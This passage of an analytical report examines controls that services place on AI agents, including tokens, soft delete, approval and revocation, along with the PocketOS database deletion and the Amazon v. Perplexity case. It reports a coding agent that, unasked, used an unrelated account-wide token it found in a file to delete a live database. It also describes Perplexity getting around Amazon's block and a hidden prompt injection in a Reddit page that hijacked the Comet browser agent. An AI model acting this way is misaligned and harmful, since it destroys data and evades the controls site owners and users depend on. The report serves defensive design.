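ACP reached real shops first but then lost its main outlet, Instant Checkout in ChatGPT. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, and news of its closure broke in March 2026. Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce* attributed the closure to lacklustre performance, while OpenAI's *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT* said the first version had not been flexible enough. Most shops with ChatGPT apps now appear to send customers to their own sites to pay.

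The latest ACP specification that Stripe lists is dated 17 April 2026. Lumar's *ACP*, checked on 17 November, describes adoption as still in early pilots and receding. But the restricted token has outlasted the shopping feature. Adyen's *Delegated payment spec* uses the same allowance fields, and Checkout.com, another payment company, also offers such tokens.

### Undo periods and staged changes

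With soft delete, a service marks a record as deleted and hides it, but erases it only after a waiting period during which somebody can undo the deletion. This protects against a single destructive request, which a rate limit would not stop.

An undo period works only if the agent can't bypass it. An agent that is also allowed to empty the bin or shorten the waiting period can still destroy the data permanently. Somebody also has to notice the deletion before the period ends. Railway, a cloud host, allows 48 hours. If an agent deleted a shop's order records at seven on a Friday evening, that period would end at seven on Sunday evening, before the staff came back to work.

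The service has to provide the undo because the agent's side can't. Li mentions AgentRewind, a system that returns an agent's workspace to an earlier state but treats calls to outside services as irreversible. The service can't undo some effects either. A mail provider can hold a message for a minute before sending it, but can't make the recipient forget it once they have read it. A payment service can reverse a duplicate charge, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment. Li counts such a charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

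Staging puts the delay before the change. The agent prepares a draft email, a proposed code change or a list of refunds, and nothing happens until somebody releases it. The reviewer sees the actual result, which is easier to judge than a request for permission to "modify files".

Staged work can become outdated while it waits. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a recipient's contact details change, or somebody withdraws approval, before a queued message goes out. The service should therefore check the permission again at release. If a clerk approved a $40 refund on Monday and a colleague paid it by hand on Tuesday, the queued refund should fail on Wednesday.

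### Approval through a channel the agent can't reach

With out-of-band approval, the service contacts the person directly, for instance through the bank's app on her phone, and waits for her answer there, so it doesn't have to trust a click in the agent's window. AP2's trusted surface serves the same purpose.

The confirmation channel has to be one that the particular agent can't access. A link sent by email or a code sent by text message gives no protection if the agent can read the message. An agent that controls the user's browser may be able to press the confirmation button on a web page where the user is already logged in. A service can't always tell what else an agent has access to, so a prompt that requires a fingerprint or a separate device is safer than a link.

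The prompt should also describe the exact action, and the approval should cover nothing else. In Zhou and Zhang's SUDP, the user approves a standard description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation.

### How quickly does a cancelled token stop working?

Revocation means cancelling a token before it expires. If the service checks the token with the authorization server on every request, the next request after the cancellation fails. If the service only checks the token's signature and expiry time, a cancelled token keeps working until it expires, which may be five minutes or several hours later. Two intermediate options are to cache the authorization server's last response for a short time or to keep a list of cancelled tokens that haven't yet expired.

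In May, GitHub was introducing login tokens that it can check without a database lookup, because the lookups had added to the load during traffic spikes. Tokens like these help a service cope with heavy traffic, but the service needs an extra mechanism to cancel them quickly.

The refund allowance limits how much money can be lost during a delay. Suppose an attacker takes over the lamp shop's agent when its $200 allowance is full and refilling at $50 an hour. The staff notice after three hours and cancel the token, but it keeps working for another hour. The attacker can take at most 200 + 50 × 4 = $400, of which the last $50 is due to the slow cancellation. Without an allowance, the attacker could take everything left in the account during that fourth hour.

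Cancelling a token also doesn't stop work already under way, such as a queued refund. The service has to find and stop that work separately.

### What the controls cost legitimate automation

| Control | Harm it limits | Harm it leaves | Cost to legitimate automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Floods of requests | A single destructive request; slow, steady abuse | Delays at busy times |
| Quota on money or records | Total loss in a given period | Any loss within the quota | Genuine rushes have to wait |
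| Idempotency key | Accidental repeats of one action | Wrong actions; repeats with a new key | Very little, once the software supports it |
| Payment mandate or restricted token | Overspending; use at the wrong shop | Bad purchases within the limits | A new approval if the price rises |
| Soft delete | Permanent loss of data | Leaks; deletions nobody notices in time | Extra storage; slower erasure of unwanted data |
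| Staging with outside approval | Any action the reviewer recognises as wrong | Actions the reviewer approves without reading | The task stops until somebody answers |
| Revocation | Further harm after discovery | Harm already done; work already queued | Everything that relies on the token stops |

Data leaks are the hardest harm to contain with these controls. Once an agent has sent the shop's customer list to a stranger, an undo period can't recover it. A quota on how many customer records an agent may read would at least reduce the size of the leak, and would rarely hinder an agent that handles one claim at a time.

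Idempotency keys and soft delete add so little burden that platforms can apply them to every caller, whether a person, a script or an agent. Outside approval is a heavier burden, since an agent working overnight may lose eight hours waiting for a reply. It makes most sense for actions that are both rare and impossible to reverse, such as closing an account.

Cutting off access by mistake can also do harm. On 26 May, GitHub's automated account review wrongly suspended the account that its automation service, GitHub Actions, uses to log in. For an hour and a half, every newly queued job failed. Staff restored the account at 12:16, but some jobs kept failing until 12:56, after engineers had cleared an outdated copy of the account's status from another system. A similar outdated copy could also keep a cancelled agent running.

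Limits that are too tight cause less obvious damage, and a service may set them that way to hold back a competitor's agent. Overly tight limits can also hurt the service itself. While recovering from an outage on 6 August, GitHub had to raise some of its internal rate limits because they were slowing the repair.

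## What did the PocketOS deletion show about missing limits?

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. Railway, which hosted the database, already had a 48-hour undo period, but it only covered deletions that customers made on Railway's website, and the agent used the API.

### One request on a Friday afternoon

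Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, posted the fullest account the next day, under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the disk on which Railway stores a database.

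To do that it needed a token. It searched the files it could read and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses for its services. The agent then sent Railway a single request, which in slightly simplified form was:

```
POST https://backboard.railway.app/graphql/v2
Authorization: Bearer [token]

mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
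```

This request did not show whether the volume held test data or a company's live bookings. Railway deleted the volume because the token was valid, and the live bookings were on it. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

Reports differ on the date of the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives Friday 25 April, but the 25th was a Saturday. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the 24th, as does the database's own entry for the incident.

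When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. This reply, which many headlines called a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards and has no log of its earlier processing to consult. The agent also quoted one of its standing rules, which forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, and the rule as quoted didn't mention cloud storage.

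### What became of the data

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their rental cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. He spent the day helping firms reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest firms were missing from the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them.

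Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than the first headlines suggested, though PocketOS's customers went about three days without their recent records.

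Railway's explanation of the backups differs from Crane's. In the company's blog reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data centre failure. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway's staff used. PocketOS could not reach a recent copy by itself and had to wait for Railway.

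### The dispute over blame

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, but Railway more. He had paid for the most capable model and written safety rules, and Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, but none of this stopped the agent. He concludes that instructions to a model are only advisory and that the service has to enforce limits in its API and tokens. His main complaints about Railway are that it deleted a live database without asking for confirmation and that its tokens were "effectively root", so any of them could do anything.

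He was partly wrong on that last point. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access. An account token covers everything the customer has, a workspace token covers one team's projects, a project token can cover a single environment, such as staging, and OAuth is for outside apps. PocketOS had an account token. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process of creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

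Philip Balinov writes in *5 Lessons from the 9-Second AI Agent That Deleted a Production Database*, an analysis for the security company Mondoo, that Railway let customers limit a token to one environment, but PocketOS hadn't done so. He adds that customers couldn't limit a token to certain operations, so PocketOS couldn't create one that managed web addresses without also being able to delete volumes.

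Balinov correctly adds that a project token for staging could not have reached the live volume, but such a token may not have suited the job. If the web addresses belonged to PocketOS's live services, the company would have needed a project token for the live environment. Railway's *Public API* lists no limits on what a project token can do within its environment, so the agent could presumably have deleted the volume with the live token too.

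Some developers had little sympathy for Crane. They pointed out that APIs exist so that programs can act with nobody at the keyboard, and that Railway had carried out a request made with a valid credential. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* also warned that the call would "permanently delete the volume and all its data", and Crane himself quotes documentation saying that wiping a volume deletes its backups. After reading Crane's post, sungkhum started a discussion on Railway's forum titled *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* One reply said that customers should be fine as long as they don't leave a live key in a random file.

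This criticism is convincing about the backups, because PocketOS could have kept a recent copy with another company and hadn't. It is less convincing about the token, since Crane says he would never have stored it if he had known what it could do, and Railway acknowledges that its process was unclear. An undo period is also compatible with the argument that an API should simply carry out requests, because the service still accepts the request.

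Railway's staff also knew that the API lacked the website's 48-hour undo period. The company introduced that period in August 2025, when it told customers they could restore a deleted volume with one click (Railway, 2025). Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same API call. An employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the undo period applied only to the website, and did not offer to look for an off-site copy. The post doesn't mention an agent, so people could evidently make the same mistake and be just as unable to undo it.

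Much less is known about Cursor's and Anthropic's part in the incident. By the time the data was restored, Tom's Hardware had found no statement from either company. As a result, public discussion has mostly been about the company that published an explanation.

### What Railway changed

Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour undo period to deletions made through the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) attributes the change to the incident and says that a person hesitates before running a bad command, while an agent "calls the next tool".

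Railway also began to delay the deletion of a volume's backups, which gives customers longer to react but doesn't make the backups independent of the volume. The December version of Railway's *Backups* still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A separate Railway guide advises customers to export their own copies in case they lose the volume itself.

Abdelwahab promised to look again at how Railway presents its tokens. The explanations have since improved, and in a guide for agents, Railway tells them to choose the narrowest token that does the job. The tokens have changed less. In August, a forum user, dimau, asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token to give to an agent, and the accepted answer was that Railway had none. An app that connects through OAuth can request "viewer" access to projects that the user picks, but customers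 can't create a token with that access on the website.

Abdelwahab recommended that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which gives them short-lived tokens for projects the user has chosen. Railway's *Changelog #0286* (2026) announced the server a week before the deletion, so PocketOS could already have used it. But using it would not have helped while the old token was still in a file the agent could read.

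He also overstated the server's safety when he claimed that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The tools that Railway listed in December include one that deletes a backup and one that resets a database password. The server marks destructive actions and relies on the agent software to ask the user about them. By default, the connection now reuses the login already on the user's computer, and only users who connect through OAuth instead get the choice of projects. Railway advises customers to keep the server away from critical systems where possible.

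### Would other controls have saved the database?

Crane and Railway agree about the request and the token, so we can work out fairly well what each control would have done.

| Control | Effect on this deletion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the agent's instructions | None | The agent had rules and deleted the volume anyway |
| Rate limit | None | The agent needed only one request |
| Token for web addresses only | Prevented it | Railway would have refused the deletion, but it offered no such token |
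| Token for one environment | Prevented it if the environment was staging | A token for the live environment could presumably still delete the volume |
| Token that soon expires | Probably prevented it | An old token in a file would no longer have worked |
| Token bound to a key | Depends | The agent may have been able to read the key as well |
| Signed agent identity | None | The agent was using PocketOS's own valid token |
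| Second API request to confirm | Probably none | The agent could have sent it |
| Approval on a person's phone | Prevented it | Nobody at PocketOS wanted the deletion, though a busy person might have approved it |
| 48-hour soft delete | Shortened the loss | Crane noticed within minutes and could have undone it |
| Recent backup elsewhere | Shortened the loss | PocketOS would have lost only the changes since the last copy |
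| Revocation | None | The deletion was over before anyone could react |

Soft delete would have worked whatever mistakes PocketOS and the agent had made beforehand. It would not have required PocketOS to understand its tokens or Railway to recognise an agent. Somebody would have had to notice the deletion in time, but that was easy here because the company's whole product had stopped working.

Balinov favours deletion protection, a setting on large cloud platforms that makes the service refuse to delete a database until somebody turns the protection off. He argues that this setting alone would have made the agent's request fail. That is true of the first request, but an agent with an account-wide token might then have been able to turn the setting off. Some developers say they want their agents to do this when they ask for a deletion. Deletion protection is more reliable if turning it off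 requires a permission that the agent's token lacks.

Crane demanded a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. This is stricter than the typed "DELETE" that critics ridiculed, since an agent can type a word as easily as it can send a request. It would also have stopped legitimate programs that delete old volumes overnight.

Staging, where changes wait for a person to release them, seems to have prevented a similar loss on Railway a month later. On 26 May, danniel-porto (2026) complained in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's built-in agent had responded to a database crash by erasing the volume and creating a new one. Railway's support bot replied that the user's screenshots showed both changes marked "Discarded", so the agent had only proposed them and the data should still be there. The user never confirmed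 this, so the evidence isn't conclusive. If the bot was right, an agent had again tried to delete a live volume, but this time the platform did not carry out the deletion.

### When a service cancels access

Revoking access would not have stopped a nine-second deletion, but it can help when the harm takes days. In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, a sales chat tool made by Salesloft, to copy data from companies that had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. The harm came from people with valid credentials rather than from an agent's mistake, and their requests appeared to Salesforce to come from an app its customers had approved.

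*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every active Drift token, including the refresh tokens. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 Salesloft customers were affected.

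The cancellation closed that route for all of them at once, which no single customer could have done. It came twelve days after the first thefts and two days after the last that Larsen and colleagues mention, so it is unclear from the dates how much further theft it prevented. It could not recover the data the thieves had already copied. They searched that data for passwords and cloud access keys, which would keep working elsewhere until their owners replaced them.

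A second set of tokens, for Drift's email connection, stayed active for longer. The thieves used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this and cancelled the tokens on 28 August. The tokens' narrow reach limited the damage in the meantime. According to Larsen and colleagues, they worked only for accounts connected to Drift, not for others at the same company.

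Revocation also affected customers who had nothing to do with the theft. On 28 August, Salesforce disabled its connections to all of Salesloft's products. Martin reports in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks* that Salesforce later restored everything except Drift. Disrupting those customers seems reasonable when nobody yet knows how far a theft extends.

On 19 May, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, an automated system at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in *Incident Report* that Google restored access to the account ten minutes after Railway found the cause, but that disks, machines and networks had to recover separately. The outage lasted about eight hours, and at its worst nothing that customers ran on Railway was reachable. During the recovery, GitHub's rate limits blocked some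 users from logging in because Railway's systems were retrying so many requests at once. No AI agent was involved, but a service that automatically suspends accounts for agent-like behaviour could cause a similar outage, and the suspended company's customers would have even less warning than the company.

### How much can a few incidents prove?

Several later reports from 2026 describe incidents like the PocketOS deletion, but far less public detail is available about them. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data, and Antipov blames unrestricted permissions in the summary. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported in October that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition.

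Some similar cases have little to do with outside services. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. If the files were on the developer's own computer, as the headline suggests, no outside service could have blocked the deletion.

The well-documented PocketOS deletion shows that a capable model with written safety rules can delete live data without being asked, and that a customer may not know what its tokens can do. It also shows how this particular loss could have been avoided, because both sides describe the same request. Crane, Abdelwahab and Balinov still each have an interest in how people interpret the incident. Crane was an angry customer, Abdelwahab's post promotes Railway's own agent products, and Balinov works for a company that sells security software.

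Incident counts alone can't show how often agents cause such harm. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a security company that sells a product for controlling agents, lists 188 cases, none involving an attacker. That is enough to show that the PocketOS deletion was not a freak accident. But calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks agents completed safely, and comparing agents with people would require both figures for people too. The forum user who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April got one reply and no news coverage, so the press probably makes agents look worse than people.

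Published cases are also a poor guide to which limits work best. When a service refuses a deletion, the agent gets an error message and usually nobody writes about it. The discarded changes in May are on record only because the user believed the data was gone.

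## May a platform refuse an agent that its user has authorised?

Since 2025 Amazon has tried to keep one company's shopping agent off its site, even though the customers who use the agent want it there. In August 2026 a US appeals court decided that Amazon probably can't use the federal anti-hacking law to block the agent.

The ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit the agent. Amazon may still try to block it by technical means, and may forbid customers from using it. A US shop can therefore usually refuse an agent, but it may struggle to enforce the refusal against the agent's developer.

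### The block and the way round it

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser much like Google Chrome but with an optional agent called the Assistant. If a customer asks the Assistant to buy a lamp on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page in her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. A model there works out the next step and sends back an instruction, such as clicking a button, which Comet carries out on her computer. Amazon receives an ordinary request from a logged-in customer.

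*Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter by Amazon's lawyer (Kaba, 2025), gives Amazon's side of the history. In November 2024, before Comet existed, Perplexity was buying goods for its users through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Customers risked trouble with returns because the orders weren't in their names. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms.

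In early August 2025, Amazon noticed Perplexity's Comet agent operating in customers' accounts. Comet was identifying itself as Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to declare the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon put up a technical block. According to Kaba, Perplexity released a new version of Comet that bypassed the block within 24 hours.

The letter, dated 31 October, gave Perplexity until the following Monday to identify the agent and stop evading Amazon's controls. Perplexity responded on 4 November with a blog post that accused Amazon of bullying, and Amazon sued the same month. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the agent out while the case went on. Law360 reported on 17 March that the appeals court had paused the injunction.

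### A law written for break-ins

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 and a similar California law. Under the CFAA provision at issue on appeal, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, obtained information, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. "Protected computer" includes any computer used in interstate commerce, so Amazon's servers easily qualify. Violating the provision is also a crime, so a violator can be prosecuted as well as sued.

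Congress was concerned with break-ins when it wrote the federal anti-hacking law. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group and its allies filed in support of Perplexity, notes that a 1984 House report treated the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, as realistic. A Senate report two years later described a gang of adolescents who had broken into a cancer centre's records and could have altered patients' radiation doses. These reports offer little guidance on a customer who authorises a program to shop for her.

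The closest precedent favoured Amazon. Power Ventures ran a website that showed people's updates from several social networks on one page. Its users let it into their Facebook accounts, and it also caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook. Facebook demanded that it stop and tried to block it, but Power carried on. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held Power liable because the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that Judge Chesney reasoned similarly, finding Amazon likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, regardless of what its customers had permitted.

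Later decisions had narrowed the law. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, even though his purpose was improper, because he was allowed into the database. The justices compared a computer system to a set of gates that are open or closed to a particular person. They also described access as entering a system or some part of it, and that definition became central to Amazon's case.

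In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied the idea of gates to public web pages. The data company hiQ had copied LinkedIn profiles that anyone could read, and kept doing so after LinkedIn told it to stop. The court decided that a page open to everyone has no gate, so visiting it is unlikely to be "without authorization".

EFF argued that *hiQ* should also apply to the Amazon case, since most of Amazon's pages are public. That argument works for an agent that only compares products, but it is much less convincing for one that buys them, because the user's address, stored card and order history are behind a login.

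### Who enters Amazon's computers?

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested an analogy, quoted by Stockopedia, in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. Amazon would probably have won on that view, but the three judges unanimously rejected it on 4 August.

Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, started with how the computers connect. Only the browser on the customer's machine exchanges data with Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from that machine and send instructions back.

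He then asked whether Perplexity was nevertheless entering Amazon's computers by using the Assistant as its tool. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers were not passive, since they sent the Assistant instructions on where to go. The court found that the customer was the one who entered, with the Assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves count as entry.

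The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read that word to mean a person or a company. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes."

Because the law also carries criminal penalties, the court applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve a real ambiguity in favour of the accused. If Perplexity's access were illegal, its users might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise shopping with an AI browser. California's law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer. But the court thought that this law was also directed at the person who gains access or causes it, so that claim failed too.

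The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook, and because the earlier court had mostly discussed authorisation and had assumed access. They also considered UpVoice, a browser extension made by BrandTotal that collected data Facebook had already sent to users' computers. A district court had found no access in that case. The Assistant does more than collect data, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that, as with UpVoice, the developer's servers did not communicate with the website, which was the similarity the judges cared about.

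An injunction also depends on the harm each side would suffer. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), a worse shopping experience seemed to the judges an abstract injury, and they thought customers would blame it on the Assistant they had chosen. They also found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited. They concluded that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology for little reason.

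On 18 August, Amazon asked the court to reconsider. Davis, in *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, quotes Amazon as complaining that the ruling had weakened site owners' control over "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents". The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost reported the next day in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

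### Is the location of the server a good test?

Amazon's lawyer argued at the hearing that the customer can't be doing the shopping alone, because it stops if somebody cuts the connection between Perplexity and the customer's computer.

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical commentary written after the hearing, argues that the agent depends on Perplexity's servers only because of how Perplexity built it. Perplexity could instead ship a smaller model that runs entirely on the customer's machine. The agent would then keep working if the connection to Perplexity failed, and Amazon would presumably object just as much.

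The same commentary gives an example that supports the opposite conclusion. An agent browser accepts commands from its developer's servers, and its design doesn't guarantee that those commands come from the customer's request. A developer could use thousands of customers' browsers to visit sites it chose for its own purposes, and all the traffic would come from the customers' computers.

Together the two examples suggest that control is a better test than the route the data takes. The judges left open whether a developer that exercised more control over its agent might count as accessing the site itself. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented alongside McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, expects courts to examine closely what each developer does for its users. He thinks a developer that crosses some "undefined and currently invisible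 line" would become legally responsible for the visit, and he predicts inconsistent results and high legal costs while courts work out where that line is.

For now, it matters a great deal whose computer an agent connects from. OpenAI's dots browse from OpenAI's own computers, so the developer's machine contacts the shop's website. The August ruling may not protect that arrangement. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, sees a strong incentive for developers to run agents through users' browsers instead. That would not make an agent less likely to follow an injected instruction, and it could make the agent harder for a shop to recognise, because the requests would come from thousands of home connections instead of one company's data centres.

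### What Amazon can still do

The judges decided one element of two anti-hacking laws, on the evidence available at an early stage of the case, and wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. Their reading does not bind federal courts in other parts of the country. According to the law firm WSGR, no other federal appeals court had yet ruled on the point.

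A footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. LinkedIn's case against hiQ suggests that this power may be effective. LinkedIn lost the argument about hacking but later persuaded the district court that hiQ had broken its user agreement. The case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages, according to Ropes & Gray.

Amazon's most obvious contract claim is against its customers, who accepted its conditions when they opened their accounts. It could close the account of anyone who shops with an undeclared agent, though few shops would want to do that to paying customers. To bring a claim against Perplexity, Amazon would need something more, such as proof that Perplexity had itself accepted the conditions or had wrongly induced customers to break them. Goldman mentions a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated a company whose software bought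 up scarce concert tickets. As he understands the facts, customers ran the software themselves and the company relayed their requests through its own internet addresses. Amazon might win against Perplexity on a similar theory.

### Amazon's case for a right to refuse

Amazon's central argument is that Perplexity's Comet should operate openly. In its public statement, Amazon compares Comet to food-delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's or an airline's decision not to take part. On this view, Perplexity is a company with its own product and commercial interests, so it should have to ask permission as those companies do.

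Declared agents are also easier to block after an incident. Amazon says its staff had to trace Comet's undeclared agent and build a block, then do the work again after Perplexity evaded the block.

The security risk is real. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by Brave, a rival browser maker, in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page containing a hidden instruction. The attacker gained control of the user's Perplexity account and took email from her Gmail. A similar instruction in a product photograph might make the agent buy the wrong goods or write a false review. Kaba adds that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. EFF replies, citing the court record, that passwords stay on the user's device. Both statements can be true, because a company's terms may let it collect data that its product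 does not collect.

Amazon also complains about the quality of Comet's shopping. Amazon's site may offer to add a lamp to a delivery already on its way, and Kaba says that Comet doesn't pass on the offer. The agent may miss a better price or leave out information the customer needs. A shop has some interest in this because customers may blame it for a bad purchase, though the appeals court expected customers to blame the Assistant.

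These arguments support disclosure better than exclusion. Amazon could require agents to identify themselves and then admit them on conditions, perhaps with the customer confirming each order by phone prompt. But Amazon had said before Comet's launch that Perplexity's AI products would not be welcome, so Perplexity had reason to expect that Amazon would block the agent if Perplexity declared it.

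That explains Perplexity's conduct but doesn't fully excuse it. Copying Chrome's User-Agent text is weak evidence of deceit by itself, because Vivaldi and Brave often do the same so that websites work properly in them. If Amazon's account is right, Perplexity released a new version within a day of being blocked, which is much stronger evidence that it knew Amazon had refused and meant to carry on.

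### The case for the user's choice of tool

Perplexity argues that the Assistant acts on the customer's behalf. She could visit the site, search for a lamp and buy it with her own card, but she has chosen to have software do this for her. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported a blog post in which Perplexity said companies have no right to discriminate against people based on which AI represents them. Wealthy people have long sent assistants to shop for them, and Educated Guesswork notes that an agent could give the same help to people who can't afford a human assistant.

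People using web browsers have traditionally been free to enlarge a page's text, translate it or block its advertisements without the site's permission. EFF fears that if a site could use the criminal law against software it dislikes, password managers and screen readers for blind people would also be at risk. It recalls that in 2020 Facebook threatened the small developer of the Friendly Social Browser under anti-hacking laws because the browser changed how Facebook looked to its users.

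Journalists and researchers depend on similar tools. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that automated collection is often the only way to investigate a platform at the scale on which it operates. EFF gives two examples. ProPublica used software that simulated an Amazon shopper and found that the site's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. Researchers who automated inquiries to Airbnb hosts found that guests with distinctively African American names were 16% less likely to be accepted than identical guests with distinctively white names. Both investigations embarrassed the platforms, which would have had good reason to refuse permission.

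Unlike a screen reader, which changes what one person perceives, a shopping agent places orders, and the shop has to deal with the returns and disputed payments when the agent makes a mistake. The browser tradition strongly supports agents that read. It also supports a customer's right to choose an agent that buys, but it is a less persuasive reason for keeping the shop from knowing about that agent.

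### When the gatekeeper has an agent of its own

Perplexity also threatens two of Amazon's own services, its shopping assistant and its advertising. In April, EFF described the assistant, Rufus, as covering only goods on Amazon, so it couldn't tell a customer that a lamp was cheaper elsewhere. Companies also pay Amazon to put their products near the top of its search results, and an outside agent can ignore those placements. SiliconANGLE (2025) raised this advertising income as a possible motive soon after the dispute became public. Law360 reported that Perplexity later told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competitors and "bombard" people with advertisements.

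Amazon may be sincerely worried about prompt injection and also glad to have a reason to keep a competitor out. As Goldman puts it, site operators need the power to turn away hostile visitors but will also claim more power than they need.

Shoppers can lose a lot of money when companies block price-comparison tools. EFF cites research by the law professor Charles Duan, who reported that hindering fare-comparison services let airlines such as Southwest raise some prices by more than 20%, at an estimated cost to travellers of $7.3 billion a year. EFF presented this figure to the court as an advocate, and it concerns airlines, so it can't be applied to Amazon. But it suggests that the sums at stake may be far larger than the cost of a few bad purchases by agents.

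In May 2025 Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns, changed its API terms to forbid other companies from copying messages in bulk or using them to train language models. It also cut the rate at which commercial apps it had not approved for its marketplace could read conversations, to one request a minute and 15 messages per request. At that rate an app can read at most 21,600 messages a day, so it would need more than six weeks to read a million. Apps that a customer had built for its own use kept the higher limit.

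Slack presented the changes as protection for customers' data, and that argument has some merit. If another company keeps its own copy of a customer's messages, a message the customer deletes in Slack may survive in that copy. Three months after the changes, the thieves who stole Drift's tokens showed how much data an outside connection can leak. But Drift's customers had approved the app, so approval does not guarantee safety.

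The changes also hurt Slack's competitors. Glean, which sells a tool for searching across all of a company's software, had built its product on a stored index of data from services like Slack. Slack sells its own AI search, and Salesforce sells agents. Customers' own apps kept the higher limit, so the load on Slack's servers was probably not the main reason for the lower one. Slack did let outside companies search messages live without storing them. This addresses part of the privacy concern and leaves some room for competition, but Slack still controls what a rival's search can find.

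US competition law gives excluded developers limited help. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that even a powerful company usually has no duty to deal with its rivals, and described the exceptions narrowly. A developer in Glean's position would have to show more than harm to its business from the new terms.

### Banks that have to open the door

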